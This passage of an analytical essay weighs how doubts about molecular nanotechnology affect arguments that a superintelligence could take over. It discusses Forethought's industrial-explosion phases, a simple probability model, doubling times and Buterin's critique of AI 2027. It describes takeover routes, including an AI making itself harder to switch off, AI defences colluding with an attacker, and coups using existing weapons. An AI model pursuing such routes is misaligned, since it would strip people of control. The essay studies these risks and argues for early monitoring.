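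Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, also puts nanotechnology last. In its podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide an "industrial explosion" into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without them, and finally atomically precise manufacturing arrives. They discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, and suggest that twice a rival's economic output could mean a 30-year lead in technology. A country or an AI might therefore become dominant before the third phase begins.

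In all three accounts, nanotechnology either comes after the AI has gained power or is unnecessary for gaining it. Most of the objections to Drexler's machinery therefore don't apply to these accounts, but they depend on assumptions about politics, robots and human trust that the beaker scenario doesn't require.

### Chance, speed, visibility and time

How much should doubts about nanotechnology lower the probability of a takeover? Suppose a superintelligence is trying to take over. Let n be the chance that it can get the technology in time, a its chance of success if it does, and b its chance of success otherwise. The overall chance is

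na + (1 − n)b

Suppose a is 90% and the doubts reduce n from 50% to 5%. Someone who thinks the AI would succeed 60% of the time without nanotechnology should lower their overall estimate from 75% to about 62%. Someone who puts b at 10% should go from 50% to 14%. These numbers are also only illustrations, but they show why two people can agree about the chemistry and disagree about how likely the AI is to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares think b is very high, so the chemistry barely affects their conclusion.

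The effect on speed is clearer. Industry has to double about ten times to grow a thousandfold:

| Time per doubling | Who uses this figure | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | AI 2027, for a self-contained robot economy | 10 years |
| 1 week | Forethought, as a possibility for an industrial explosion | 10 weeks |
| 1 hour | Drexler, roughly, for nanofactories | 10 hours |

The robot economy in AI 2027 grows faster than the first row suggests because it can convert existing factories and trade with people, but the build-up still takes years. If doubts about nanotechnology rule out only the last row, a takeover that depends on a new industrial base would take weeks or years rather than hours. A coup that uses existing weapons and institutions could still be sudden.

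Large robot factories are also much easier to see than a beaker, but people may not recognize them as a threat. In AI 2027, governments approve the factories, investors profit from them, and the public enjoys the results. Christiano warned that there may be no "fire alarm" and that the world might respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the danger. So a slower takeover gives a warning only if someone checks what the AI is trying to do as well as what it is building.

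Time can help the defenders if they use it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives only one side the benefit of advanced AI. He says people's defences should also be far better in a world with such powerful technology, and he considers the biological attack "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes. His argument is weaker if the defences run on AIs that are working with the attacker, as they partly do in AI 2027, and stronger if people have several independent systems they can trust.

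An AI that still needs human workers and power stations has a reason to keep people alive and cooperative. While it depends on them, people could in principle switch it off or limit its access to factories, but it could also use that time to make itself harder to remove. Doubts about nanotechnology therefore increase the value of early monitoring and of keeping control over physical industry, since both could still work in this case but would be nearly useless in the beaker scenario.

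### Does the example hurt the case?

Some people who worry about AI wish that Yudkowsky had chosen another example. *For FAI* asked whether molecular nanotechnology put their "best foot forward". One participant called some of Drexler's writing from the 1980s "cringe-worthy" and complained that nobody held him accountable for it. titotal also objected to the term "diamondoid bacteria", which Yudkowsky seems to have coined in 2021. It sounds like an established scientific term, so anyone who looks it up and finds only Yudkowsky may assume he made up the science too. The philosopher Émile Torres has cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss AI risk, calling it "patently ridiculous".

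The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) writes in *ASI existential risk* that many people mistakenly dismiss the whole danger of superintelligence because they find it implausible that one would go rogue. He thinks the more basic danger is the power superintelligence would give anyone who has it, including the ability to create dangerous technologies more easily. Someone who finds diamond nanobots implausible could make a similar mistake and never consider less exotic routes to takeover.

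Defenders answer that the example only illustrates their general claim that a superintelligence would find a way to win, which is hard to grasp without an example. Critics ask how it would win, then attack the details of any way that defenders describe. Technology that seems strange may still be possible, and CBN's placement of carbon dimers has already refuted some confident dismissals.

That is a fair answer to ridicule, but not to technical criticism. Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology because he thought researchers had analysed it in unusual detail. If it turns out to be much harder than he supposed, he should become at least slightly less confident that a superintelligence could easily find another quick route. How much less depends on how far his confidence rested on this example. Even if diamondoid bacteria won't work, critics still have to answer the scenarios that use robots, persuasion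 or ordinary weapons before they can conclude that AI can't take over.
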